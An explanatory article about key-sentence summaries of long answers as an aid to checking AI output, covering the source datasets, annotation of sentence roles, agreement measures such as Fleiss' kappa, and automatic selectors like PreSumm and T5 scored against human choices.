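# Key-sentence summaries of long answers as an aid to checking AI output

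## Why long answers are hard to check and what a key-sentence summary is

A key-sentence summary consists of the sentences that carry a long answer's main content, quoted word for word. A person or a program selects them and shows them either alone or as highlights in the full text. The idea comes from research on long-form question answering, in which a system answers an open question with several sentences or paragraphs instead of a name, a date or a short phrase. To check such an answer, a reader first has to find the main claim among the background, examples and asides. Researchers have suggested that key sentences could help readers find it.

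### Where the long answers come from

Older question-answering datasets mostly had short answers, averaging from about 2 words in a set of trivia questions to about 14 in a set of search queries. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large collection of long answers. It contains 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for explanations that a small child could follow, each with its highest-voted answer. The answers average 130 words and 6.6 sentences. One user asked how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The 327-word answer starts with a correction (jellyfish do have a rough nervous system), then discusses their lack of a backbone, their short lives and how much of their body is water.

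A second source reuses mostly the same questions but gets its answers differently. For *WebGPT*, an OpenAI project, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had people search the web with a simple text browser, quote passages from the pages they found and write an answer from those passages. The team trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. The quoted passages also helped people judge the answers. Without them, the researchers argued, a judge would have to do "difficult and subjective" research of their own, and would often need expertise as well.

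The third source, Natural Questions, pairs queries that people typed into Google with paragraphs from Wikipedia. Many of the queries need only a number or a name. Research on long answers uses the others, such as what the word "China" means in Chinese. Because nobody wrote the paragraphs to answer these questions, some don't answer them. Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, sampled all three sources and found no valid answer in 15 percent of the Natural Questions pairs, compared with 10 percent for ELI5 and 1 percent for WebGPT.

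Xu and colleagues excluded answers shorter than three sentences or longer than fifteen. The remaining answers from each source average five or six sentences and 126 to 139 words. So a "long" answer in this literature is a full paragraph, and people wrote nearly all of them. Findings about these answers may not apply to a chatbot reply that fills several screens.

### Why length gets in the way

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found that people had trouble judging long answers when they tested a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard at the time. They showed volunteers a question with two answers in random order, asked them to choose one, and interviewed them afterwards. Most of the volunteers were graduate students in computer science, while the questions covered history, politics and biology, so they often could not tell whether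 an answer was correct, even with access to Wikipedia. They also complained about the length of the answers. Each pair took about two minutes on average, and many required concentration. The hardest answers to judge were partly correct but repeated or contradicted themselves.

The system's reply to the question of why almost all boats are white shows why long answers are hard to check. It first says, plausibly, that white is cheap, easy to clean and visible against the sea. Two sentences later, it claims in the same tone that many boats have "an airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat, and that this is handy for pirates. Readers who stop before that claim will probably accept the whole answer, and those who reach it have to decide how to judge an answer that is only partly right.

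The interviews are evidence about the effort of checking long answers. Krishna and colleagues did not count how often length led a volunteer to the wrong verdict, and the same volunteers had little trouble telling good answers from bad when the gap was wide. In one comparison, they preferred the human-written answer 68 percent of the time and the machine's 14 percent. The faults of the 2021 system were also fairly easy to see, so we can learn less from the interviews about how people check a fluent paragraph with one wrong fact in it. Still, the researchers concluded that paid online workers were unlikely to read long texts closely and that the field needed simpler ways for people to judge answers. One method they pointed to reveals a text one sentence at a time.

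Automatic scores could not replace reading the answers. The usual score, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. Krishna and colleagues showed that repeating the question five times scored higher than one published system. Xu, Song and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, later hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of long answers. No existing automatic measure predicted which answer the experts would prefer.

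Xu and colleagues proposed using key sentences in their 2022 study of the three datasets. They sorted every sentence into one of six roles, including a summary role for sentences that carry the main message, and found that about half of the sentences do something other than answer the question directly. They linked this finding to the previous year's interviews and suggested that highlighting the summary sentences could help human evaluators break down a long answer. They left this idea for later work and did not test it with evaluators.

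### What counts as a summary, and what counts as a good one

Potluri, Xu and Choi (2023), in *Concise Answers to Complex Questions*, studied the summarizing half of the idea. In one of their examples, someone asks why car sickness seems to hit hardest when you look down at a phone or a book. The answer, in short, is that the brain senses motion through the eyes, ears and muscles, and sickness sets in when their signals conflict. When someone reads in a moving car, their eyes are on a still page while their inner ear registers the movement.

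The full answer has five sentences, and the annotators chose the second as the key sentence. It begins "When these parts send conflicting information, the brain doesn't know which is right" and ends by naming this conflict as the cause of motion sickness. Such a small selection is typical of the study, in which annotators picked an average of 1.6 sentences out of 6.2.

That sentence shown alone is an extractive summary, which contains only sentences copied from the text. An abstractive summary puts the content into new words. For example, one system in the study produced a summary that was roughly that mixed signals about motion confuse the brain and can cause car sickness. A third option, the in-place highlight, keeps all five sentences on the screen and marks the second. Search engines already do something similar when they highlight the most relevant part of a passage.

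Each of these methods has a drawback for someone checking the answer. Copying a sentence preserves the exact claim but removes its context. "These parts" refers to nothing once the first sentence is gone, though a light rewrite can repair that. The car-sickness extract also omits the detail about looking down at a book, which was in the example, and explains only motion sickness in general. Highlighting keeps the context but leaves the reader with the whole paragraph. Abstractive summaries tend to read well, but their new wording can introduce a claim that the answer never made.

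Potluri and colleagues point out that a short answer generated separately can contain information that is missing from the long one, which is a reason to summarize the long answer instead of asking the model for a short one. They were interested in answers that a reader can expand or collapse, but the point matters even more for checking, because a person who verified the separate short answer would not have verified the long one.

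The researchers had raters judge the summaries in two steps. The raters first saw only the question and the summary, and judged adequacy, which is whether the summary answered the question adequately, partially or not at all. Then they saw the full answer as well, and judged faithfulness, which is whether the summary accurately captured the answer's main idea.

A rater could approve a key sentence for addressing the question and matching the full text even though it is false. Suppose the answer had blamed car sickness on low air pressure in the cabin. A key sentence repeating that false claim would meet both criteria. Potluri and colleagues acknowledge that their source answers, some of which came from web forums, are not always correct. That flaw is tolerable in a study of summarizing, since a faithful summary of a false answer will also be false. But if an abstractive system replaced the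 air-pressure claim with the right explanation, the reader would get a true sentence and never learn that the answer was wrong. For someone whose task is to judge the answer, that may be worse than a summary that repeats the error.

### How people check answers now

Most people say they check AI output. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable reply to an open question about checking, 75 percent said they did it at least sometimes. A quarter said they compared the output with other sources, commonly through a search engine, and 11 percent mentioned checking when something looked suspicious or clashed with what they already knew. People who did not check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the tool, or that checking would defeat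 the point of using something fast. The researchers worry about people checking only when they are suspicious, because errors that are hard to notice don't raise suspicion. The figures may also overstate how much people check, since they are self-reported and most people would probably like to have the habit.

Conversation logs show much less checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), published in November, paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message, using conversations from October 2025 or earlier that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, and in 28.7 percent of those the user asked for support or disputed the answer. This is compatible with the survey, which counted people who ever check rather than single replies, and the logs do not capture searches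 in another browser tab. The answers also gave users little to work with. Software flagged appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 percent of the answers, but only 1.33 percent included a written-out web address. The first figure is rough, since a small audit found that only about two thirds of the flagged phrases were real appeals to authority, but the gap is still wide.

Answers from better models still need checking. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models in November, both overall and for accuracy on its test of factual knowledge. On the same test, Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent at its highest effort setting. This means that it guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, when it could have declined, not that 59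 percent of all its answers were wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It measures factual recall, not how often a paragraph-long explanation contains a mistake. But it does show that one of the strongest models available often gives a wrong answer when it does not have a right one.

Key sentences could plausibly help by giving a person one claim to look up instead of a paragraph to read, which could leave more time for looking it up. They could also do harm. The mistake may be in a sentence that nobody marked, as the error about airbreathing boats might have been. A single clean sentence also gives readers less to be suspicious of, and suspicion is what prompts some people to check. Potluri and colleagues' ratings cannot show whether key sentences make people better at telling right answers from wrong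 ones, or only faster and more willing to accept them. The ratings cover adequacy and faithfulness, and no rater had to pick out the false answers. The experiments in which people did have to catch errors mostly used related aids rather than key-sentence summaries.

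## Deciding which sentences are key and collecting human labels

Before a program can learn to pick key sentences, people have to agree on what counts as key and pick some by hand. Xu and colleagues developed their six sentence roles by reading answers from the ELI5 forum and Wikipedia and asking what each sentence does.

### The six roles

A Reddit answer about the benefits of marriage in the United States contains most of these sentence types. It begins by saying that your spouse becomes your legal next of kin, so you can make medical decisions for them and own their property after they die. This is the *answer summary*, which gives the main content and could often serve as the whole reply. The next sentence adds that without marriage these decisions fall to the person's parents. Xu and colleagues call this an *answer* sentence because it addresses the question but only elaborates on the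 summary.

The writer then says this is why marriage equality mattered a few years ago. That sentence is *auxiliary information* because it relates to the topic, but nobody asked for it and the answer doesn't need it. Two sentences about a couple together for 15 years, one of whom suddenly dies, are *examples*. Writers often don't label their examples, so the guidelines told annotators to insert "for example" and check whether the paragraph still made sense.

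An *organizational* sentence introduces what comes next. For example, one writer begins a reply about why hopeless presidential candidates stay in the race by saying there are a few reasons. All other sentences are *miscellaneous*, such as complaints about other replies, pointers to other forums, and notes on what the answer leaves out or where it came from. In one such note, the writer says they learned about thermostats from the person who installed their heat pump. That sentence doesn't answer the question, so a key-sentence summary would omit it, but a reader who wants to check the answer might find it more useful than anything else in the paragraph.

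The roles are distributed differently across the three sources, but they tend to appear in similar positions. The figures are percentages of the 3,916 sentences that Xu and colleagues' annotators labelled.

| Role | ELI5 | WebGPT | Natural Questions | Usual place in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer summary | 28 | 35 | 35 | Beginning |
| Answer | 30 | 28 | 21 | Middle |
| Auxiliary information | 18 | 26 | 39 | More common towards the end |
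| Example | 13 | 8 | 5 | Middle |
| Organizational | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | Beginning |
| Miscellaneous | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | Beginning or end |

The Wikipedia paragraphs in Natural Questions have the most auxiliary information, as expected, since they weren't written to answer the questions. WebGPT answers more often start with background before giving the summary, so their first sentence is a less reliable guide to the main point.

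Xu and colleagues also report that, overall, 11 percent of sentences give auxiliary information and 23 percent give examples. They seem to have swapped these two figures, since auxiliary sentences outnumber examples in every source. Weighting the sources by size gives about 23 percent auxiliary and 11 percent examples. They also say that around half of the sentences do something other than answer the question. This is a little high, since the four non-answer roles add up to between 37 and 44 percent.

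### From six roles to a yes or no

Xu and colleagues first had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, screen out unusable question-answer pairs. Three workers judged each pair, and if only one of them objected, a fourth decided. Workers rejected a pair if the question made no sense, if it combined two questions ("what is a limpet and where does it live"), or if the answer didn't address it. They also rejected answers that mainly disputed the question's premise. For example, someone asked why people can handle spicier food as they get older, and the person answering doubted that they can. Workers rejected about 10 percent of the ELI5 answers for this reason.

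This last rule makes labelling easier, but it leaves the labelled data with few cases where the question rests on a mistake. In those cases, the correction is probably the sentence a reader most needs to see and check.

In a pilot, crowd workers struggled to assign roles, so six linguistics undergraduates did the labelling for $13 an hour. Three of them labelled each answer, giving every sentence a role and then choosing the summary from among the answer sentences. If at least two agreed on a role, it became the official label. If all three differed, they discussed it.

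Potluri and colleagues needed more data and only cared about the summary, so they dropped the other roles. They went back to crowd workers to label 1,134 answers that had passed the screening (834 from ELI5, 202 from Natural Questions and 98 from WebGPT). Each worker saw the question and the answer, split into numbered sentences, and first looked for one sentence that could answer the question by itself. If there was one, the worker selected only that sentence. Otherwise, the worker selected as few sentences as would cover the main content. These selections amounted to a yes-or-no label from each worker for every sentence in the answer.

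Three workers chose the key sentences in each answer. They had to come from English-speaking countries and have completed at least 1,000 tasks, with 95 percent accepted. They earned 50 cents per answer, or about $15 an hour, which implies two minutes per answer. The average was only 1.6 key sentences out of 6.2, partly because workers were told to choose as few as possible, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much of an answer matters.

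The instructions still leave some choices to the worker's judgment. One answer explains why green laser pointers cost more than red ones. Software split it into 14 numbered lines, two of which contain only a stray punctuation mark. Near the end, one sentence says directly that the manufacturing process and the parts make the green one more expensive. Another says that it has lots of tiny parts that somebody has to align by hand. A worker could reasonably choose either sentence, or both.

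### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two annotators give a sentence the same label. This flatters them when one label is common. If most sentences are not key, two people who mark sentences at random will still agree on most of them. Fleiss' kappa, which both teams report, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the raw agreement, which is the share of annotator pairs who gave a sentence the same label, averaged over all sentences. With three annotators, a unanimous sentence scores 1, and a two-to-one split scores 1/3 because only one of the three pairs agrees. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. Kappa is 1 when everyone always agrees and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

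Potluri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.53 for agreement between workers, which corresponds to a raw agreement of about 0.82. The workers chose about 26 percent of the sentences, so the agreement expected by chance is roughly 0.26² + 0.74², or 0.62. Kappa is the fraction of the remaining 0.38 that the workers achieved, so their raw agreement was about 0.62 + 0.53 × 0.38, or 0.82. This is approximate because it treats all answers as one pool of sentences and uses rounded averages.

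A raw agreement of 0.82 means that the three workers were unanimous on only about 73 percent of sentences. They split on the other 27 percent, which is 1.7 sentences in an answer of average length, slightly more than a worker typically chose. By the same arithmetic, at most about one sentence per answer could have received all three votes.

*KTRL+F* (2023), a paper on searching inside documents, gives a common rule of thumb that a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". Similar tasks produce similar figures. In *Answer Summarization for Technical Queries* (2022), three annotators picked useful sentences from answers to technical questions and reached an average kappa of 0.43, even after the researchers had repeatedly revised the guidelines to improve agreement. The same paper cites earlier work in which people selecting sentences from news articles usually scored below 0.3.

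Kappa can also understate how well annotators agree. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6 percent of items, yet the kappa was only 0.067. The experts labeled nearly every item "correct", so chance would have produced about 92 percent agreement. The same problem could arise with very long answers, in which perhaps one sentence in thirty is key. It helps to report the raw agreement and the share of key sentences alongside kappa.

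### Who disagrees, and about what

The crowd workers' 0.53 is practically the same as the 0.52 that the linguistics students reached on the summary role, since agreement scores can vary by much more than 0.01 depending on who does the labeling. In a pilot for *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue* (2022), 40 people marked which snippets of text were relevant to a conversation. Kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 across random groups of ten drawn from these people.

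A plain question and short instructions seem to let untrained workers agree about as well as trained students, who had the harder job of telling six roles apart. Agreement doesn't prove that either group chose well, because workers in a hurry who always picked the opening sentence would also have a perfect kappa.

Xu and colleagues compared the labels that pairs of students gave to the same sentences. When one student labelled a sentence as summary, the other agreed 70 percent of the time, chose answer 20 percent of the time and chose auxiliary 10 percent of the time. When one student chose answer, the other agreed only 40 percent of the time, and chose summary 30 percent of the time and auxiliary 20 percent. People mostly recognize examples (60 percent agreement), but they have more difficulty deciding whether a relevant sentence is the point, an elaboration of the point, or something extra.

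In the marriage answer, all three students agreed on how to label the opening summary and the remark about marriage equality, but they were not unanimous on any of the other four sentences. For example, one student labeled the sentence about the parents' right to decide "auxiliary" because it went beyond the question about benefits. That disagreement doesn't affect a key-sentence summary, because the sentence would be left out under either label, but disagreements between "summary" and "answer" do change what a reader sees.

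### Answers written by models

Xu and colleagues also had the students label 115 answers written by the 2021 system that Krishna and colleagues tested. Kappa for the six roles was 0.31, compared with 0.45 for human-written answers, and no two students chose the same role for 185 of the 1,080 sentences.

One of these answers shows why. Asked whether animals know that they are going to die, the system generated a rambling story about a dog in a room with a vacuum cleaner, which "eventually just died of exhaustion", and concluded that they don't know. The students labelled most of the answer as example and none of it as summary. Its main point was difficult to find because it barely had one. The machine's answers were also longer, averaging ten sentences compared with six for ELI5, which probably made labelling harder.

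Current models write far more coherently than earlier ones, so annotators should find their answers easier to label. Recent evidence is consistent with this but doesn't settle it. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) collected answers to contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, from eight models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K3. Two people labeled 200 sentences as making an argument, taking a position or only organizing the text. They agreed on 87.5 percent of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.80.

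That is much higher than 0.45, but three broad categories are easier to apply than six narrow ones, and these three avoid the distinction the students found hardest. Merging summary and answer in Xu and colleagues' data would similarly raise from 70 to 90 percent the chance that a second student confirms a summary label. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also had no human-written answers to compare with.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, came closer to labelling key content. They took 170 answers that models from 2023 and 2024 gave to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, and used a language model to split them into 1,913 single claims. Three annotators then labelled each claim as main, sub or irrelevant. A claim is main if, on its own, it fully or partly answers the question. For the question "What is the capital of Japan?", "It is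 Tokyo" is main, and so is "I do not know", because the label doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. "Tokyo became the capital in 1869" is sub.

A quarter of the claims were labelled main, close to the 26 percent of sentences that Potluri and colleagues' workers chose as key. Niwa and colleagues report that a majority vote settled 97 percent of the importance labels. But three people labelling at random, with three labels in these proportions, would produce a majority about 91 percent of the time, so the 97 percent is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Niwa and colleagues' second check is more convincing. Two new annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and both matched the existing label on 96 percent.

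The stand-alone test and the choice of questions probably both helped. Many of the questions, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, have a yes-or-no answer that is easy to spot. Explanations of why something happens are harder, and apparently nobody has repeated the six-role comparison on them with current models.

### Choices for anyone collecting labels

Three annotators per answer is the usual number. This costs only $1.50 per answer at Potluri and colleagues' rates, and a yes-or-no vote can't end in a tie. More annotators give a more detailed measure of which sentences matter. In *Artemis* (2020), a study of document summaries, each of five judges could pick up to three sentences for the shortest summary. On average, 2.4 sentences per document got at least two votes, and only 1.3 got at least three. Raising the cutoff from two votes to three therefore shortens the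 summary by almost half, and the researcher has to choose which cutoff to use.

An alternative is to keep the votes and treat importance as a matter of degree. *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (2026) had five people each choose the most important sentence of a five-sentence story, then ranked the sentences by votes. For 50 stories annotated twice, the two sets of rankings correlated at only 0.50. Five votes are enough to pick out the obviously important sentences, but not to rank the middle ones reliably.

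Keeping all the votes also avoids a failure of majority voting. Suppose an answer states its main point at the start, in the middle and at the end. Three annotators who each want a minimal set may choose three different versions, in which case no sentence gets a majority and none is labeled key.

In *Not Worth Mentioning?*, Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026) measured how much such repetition matters. They graded each clause of 32 documents by how many of five human summaries mentioned it. Kappa was 0.78 after they set aside looser matches between clause and summary, and it rose to 0.84 when they treated clauses with the same meaning as interchangeable. Potluri and colleagues likewise kept all three selections for each answer, so that a program could match any one of them.

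Minority votes are also worth keeping when the goal is to check an answer, because a sentence that one person in three considers essential may well contain a claim that some readers will rely on. A highlighting tool could mark such sentences more faintly instead of leaving them out.

Answers with several parts need their own rule. One reply about why people wake up just before their alarm gives two reasons, that the body has an internal clock and that people remember the few times it happened and forget the rest. A single sentence can't cover both, and missing parts were a common reason summaries failed when raters later judged them. Potluri and colleagues allowed workers to choose several sentences in such cases but urged them to look for a single one first. It might be better to have annotators list the parts of the answer and then choose a sentence for each.

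The share of an answer that is key depends on the type of question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to rate the claims in model-written answers. GPT-4o rated 39 percent of claims as vital when the question was open-ended, such as a request for information about George Washington, and 19 percent when the question had a single answer. These labels are only a rough guide because a model assigned them, but they suggest that a fixed quota of one or two sentences would suit single-answer questions better than open-ended ones.

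Whole sentences may also be too coarse a unit. In Zeldes and colleagues' documents, about half of the sentences that appeared in any summary appeared only in part. Splitting answers into single claims, as Niwa and colleagues did, solves this, but their software also rewrote the claims so that each made sense alone. Readers would then be checking a paraphrase, which would lose the main advantage of quoting the answer word for word.

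Labeling whether a claim is important is cheap compared with labeling whether it is true. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three people to read the answer, search up to ten web pages and record both kinds of label. At that price, checking all 11 claims in an average answer costs about $85. Checking only its three or so main claims would cost a little over $20, if people or programs can first identify them reliably.

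## Selecting key sentences automatically and scoring them against human choices

Potluri and colleagues used their 1,134 labelled answers to find out whether a program could pick key sentences as the annotators had. They trained programs on 70 percent of the answers, tuned them on another 15 percent, and tested them on the remaining 15 percent, about 170 answers.

### Three selectors

The simplest selector takes the first two or three sentences. It works fairly well because people usually put the main point near the beginning. *From Similarity to Structure* (2026) still describes the first three sentences as a strong baseline, especially for news. The method fails when an answer opens with background, as WebGPT answers often do, or with a remark about where the writer found the information.

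PreSumm, a summarizer that Liu and Lapata released in 2019, uses the language model BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects the words around it. From these numbers, PreSumm calculates a score for each sentence and keeps the sentences that score above a threshold. Potluri and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the tuning answers. PreSumm had been trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so they tested it both as it was and after further training on their own data.

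T5 takes in text and writes out text. The version in the study has 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It receives the question followed by the answer, with each sentence numbered, and outputs the same numbers, each labeled "summary" or "not summary", so there is no threshold to set. T5 writes the labels one after another, so each label can depend on the earlier ones, which could help it avoid picking two versions of the same point.

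### Precision, recall, F1 and exact match

To score a selection, compare it with the set of sentences that an annotator chose:

precision = shared sentences / sentences the program chose

recall = shared sentences / sentences the annotator chose

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the program picks extra sentences, and recall falls when it misses some. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. For example, a program that selects the whole answer has perfect recall, but its precision is about 0.26, the usual share of key sentences, so its F1 is about 0.41. Exact match, a stricter measure, is the percentage of answers for which the program selects exactly the same sentences as an annotator.

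With three annotators, there are three possible scores. Suppose the annotators choose sentences {1, 2}, {1} and {1, 3}, and the program chooses {1, 2, 4}.

| Annotator's choice | Shared sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| {1} | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Potluri and colleagues kept only the score from the best-matching annotator, which is 0.80 here. The mean across annotators is 0.57. There is no exact match, because no annotator chose {1, 2, 4}. A program that took the first two sentences would have scored 1.00.

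The best-match rule is reasonable when an answer has several acceptable summaries, because a program's selection can't match every annotator's when the annotators chose different sentences. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (Amar, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for the same reason. But the rule is generous, and more so with each added annotator, since another selection can raise the best score but never lower it. Scores from studies with different numbers of annotators are therefore hard to compare. Scoring against a majority vote instead would give 0.50 in this example, because only sentence 1 has two or more votes. It would help if researchers reported the mean score alongside the best match.

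### The 2023 results

These are the test scores that Potluri and colleagues reported.

| Selector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two sentences | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 11.4 |
| First three sentences | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 5.3 |
| PreSumm, news training only, with question | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 11.0 |
| PreSumm, further training, answer only | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 36.0 |
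| PreSumm, further training, with question | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 30.9 |
| T5, answer only | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 20.5 |
| T5, with question | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 25.0 |
| Human annotator | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 41.3 |

T5, when given the question, closes about 60 percent of the gap between a baseline that selects the first three sentences and a human annotator. The remaining gap is probably a little larger than it looks, because a program can match any of three annotators, while an annotator has at most two others to match.

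Adding the question raised F1 for both models, which makes sense because a paragraph's key sentences can depend on the question.

PreSumm reproduced an annotator's exact selection for 36.0 percent of test answers, compared with 25.0 percent for T5, although its F1 was lower. This version of PreSumm saw only the answer. Adding the question lowered exact match to 30.9 percent on the test answers but raised it from 28.1 to 35.9 percent on the tuning answers. The test had about 170 answers, so a difference of five points amounts to about nine answers and may well be noise. PreSumm's lead over T5 is more believable because it appears in both sets.

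PreSumm can score higher on exact match but lower on F1 because it tended to be either exactly right or well off, while T5 was more often nearly right. If we exclude each method's exact matches, which have an F1 of 1, answer-only PreSumm averages about 0.39 on the rest, compared with about 0.59 for T5 with the question and about 0.54 for the first three sentences. Exact match gives no credit for being nearly right, and it is a harsh test even for people, who passed it less than half the time.

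F1 also penalizes a missing sentence and an extra one equally, which may be wrong for someone checking an answer. An extra sentence takes a few seconds to read, but a missing one could be a main claim that the reader never sees. PreSumm with the question (0.88) and even the first three sentences (0.83) had higher recall than T5 (0.78). A tool for checking could reasonably use a lower threshold than the one that gives the best F1.

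### ROUGE and BERTScore

Abstractive summaries can't be scored by sentence number, so Potluri and colleagues used two standard scores to compare the wording of each summary with the annotators' key sentences.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this series divided by the length of the summary, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The two combine into an F1 as before. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, using BERT's numbers to measure similarity, and averages the similarities. The words don't have to be identical, so "automobile" can get most of the credit for matching "car".

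| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| First two sentences | 0.553 | 0.673 |
| First three sentences | 0.652 | 0.711 |
| Pegasus, with question | 0.588 | 0.759 |
| GPT-3, four prompts | 0.457 to 0.497 | 0.638 to 0.670 |
| Human annotator | 0.811 | 0.881 |

Pegasus is a summarizer trained on news articles, and GPT-3 was given only a short instruction to summarize the answer. On ROUGE, both scored lower than the answer's first three sentences. That is weak evidence about the quality of their summaries, because copying those sentences reproduces every word of the key sentence whenever it is among them, while a paraphrase loses points for each change. On BERTScore, Pegasus scored higher than the first three sentences, and GPT-3 trailed them by about 0.04 instead of 0.16. When people later rated the summaries, they judged GPT-3's adequate more often than Pegasus's, even though Pegasus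 had scored higher on both metrics.

The car-sickness example from the same study shows the problem. The abstractive summary, about the brain getting confused by conflicting information, shares only seven words in the same order with the 24-word key sentence, so its ROUGE-L is about 0.3. Replacing "conflicting" with "matching" in the key sentence turns the claim into nonsense, but 23 of the 24 words stay in place and the score is 0.96. BERTScore would probably also stay high. Neither score can detect a false claim, and in a summary used to check facts, changing one word can matter more than rewording the whole sentence.

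### Asking a current model for sentence numbers

A modern chatbot can select sentences without special training. *StrucSum* (2025), for example, treats summarization as giving a language model all the sentences of a document and asking for a subset. In the usual method, which Amar and colleagues describe, a program splits the text into numbered sentences and the model replies with the numbers of the ones it selects.

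The prompt would contain the question, the numbered sentences of the answer and much the same instructions that the annotators had. The program should reject any number the model returns that doesn't match a sentence, then display the chosen sentences from its own stored copy of the answer. The displayed text is sure to be verbatim because the model doesn't write any of it.

Sentence numbers can only identify whole sentences. To highlight part of a sentence, the model has to copy out the words, and Amar and colleagues found that models sometimes omit words, paraphrase or make something up when told to copy. To correct this, their program first searches the source for an exact match. If there is none, it looks for the passage with the smallest edit distance, the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A checking tool should then show the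 passage from the source instead of the model's copy, because even a one-word difference, such as a missing "not", can reverse the meaning. If the closest passage is still very different from the copy, the tool should show nothing.

Prompted models tend to choose too many sentences. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) includes a prompt for extracting sentences verbatim that allows three from a document of six sentences or fewer. Three would be nearly twice as many as the annotators chose from a typical answer in the 2023 study.

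Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) measured over-selection directly in *ACL-Verbatim*. They gave models a search query and a passage from a research paper, and asked for the parts that helped answer the query. They scored the output by the words it shared with human highlights, which is fairer than requiring identical boundaries. If someone highlights two 45-character stretches separated by 10 characters, and a program highlights all 100, an exact-boundary score is zero even though 90 percent of the selection is right.

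The best prompted model, GLM-5, reached a word-level F1 of 48.7 out of 100. A model with only 150 million parameters, trained for the task, reached 53.6. Its precision was higher than GLM-5's (65.4 against 44.5), but its recall was lower (45.4 against 53.8). Much of the difference came from the 53 passages, out of 100, that contained nothing relevant. The small model returned nothing for 60 passages, while one version of Mistral Small did so for only 35. The small model also outscored Qwen 3.6, the prompted model that produced its training labels.

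This advantage may not carry over to long answers, which nearly always contain something that answers the question. The test also had only 20 queries and didn't include the strongest commercial models. But Amar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a closer task, choosing one to three sentences of a news article that cover a given aspect of the story. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters scored 40.6 after training on examples of the task and up to 43.2 with additional training data, compared with 33.9 for GPT-4 with two examples in the prompt. That version of GPT-4 dates from April 2024, so the gap may be smaller now. The trained models probably learn in large part the annotators' habits, such as how much to select, which a prompt has to convey some other way.

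### Whether models and people agree about what is important

A model could follow the instructions perfectly and still prioritize different information than the reader would. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences by having 13 models summarize documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They tracked which questions each summary could still answer. If a model's 10-word summary of a clinical trial names the condition being treated but omits the study design, the model apparently prioritizes the condition. Eighteen people with relevant training then rated the importance of the same questions from 1 to 5.

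Each model's priorities hardly changed between runs and were similar to those of other models. They correlated much less with the human ratings, at most 0.35 when inferred from the summaries and at most 0.53, for GPT-4o, when the researchers asked the models to rate the questions directly. In one case, three physicians all rated a trial's statistical results 5 out of 5, while the models' summaries implied a score of 2.5. Someone checking a medical answer would most want to look up those results.

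Trienes and colleagues describe the agreement with people as weak to moderate, but the raters didn't agree with each other very well either. The correlation between raters ranged from 0.16 for astrophysics papers to 0.60 for meeting transcripts and averaged 0.37 across the four types of document, so GPT-4o's 0.53 isn't low by comparison.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, made the comparison with newer models and without paid raters. They work for Glasp, a company whose users highlight web pages for their own purposes, and collected 2,523 sets of these highlights from 120 pages. Eighteen models ranked each page's sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth, which is 14 out of 70 sentences on a page of median length. Out of 14 sentences each, two readers chose about 4.1 of the same sentences, and GPT-5.4 and Claude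 Opus 5 chose about 8.7 of the same ones.

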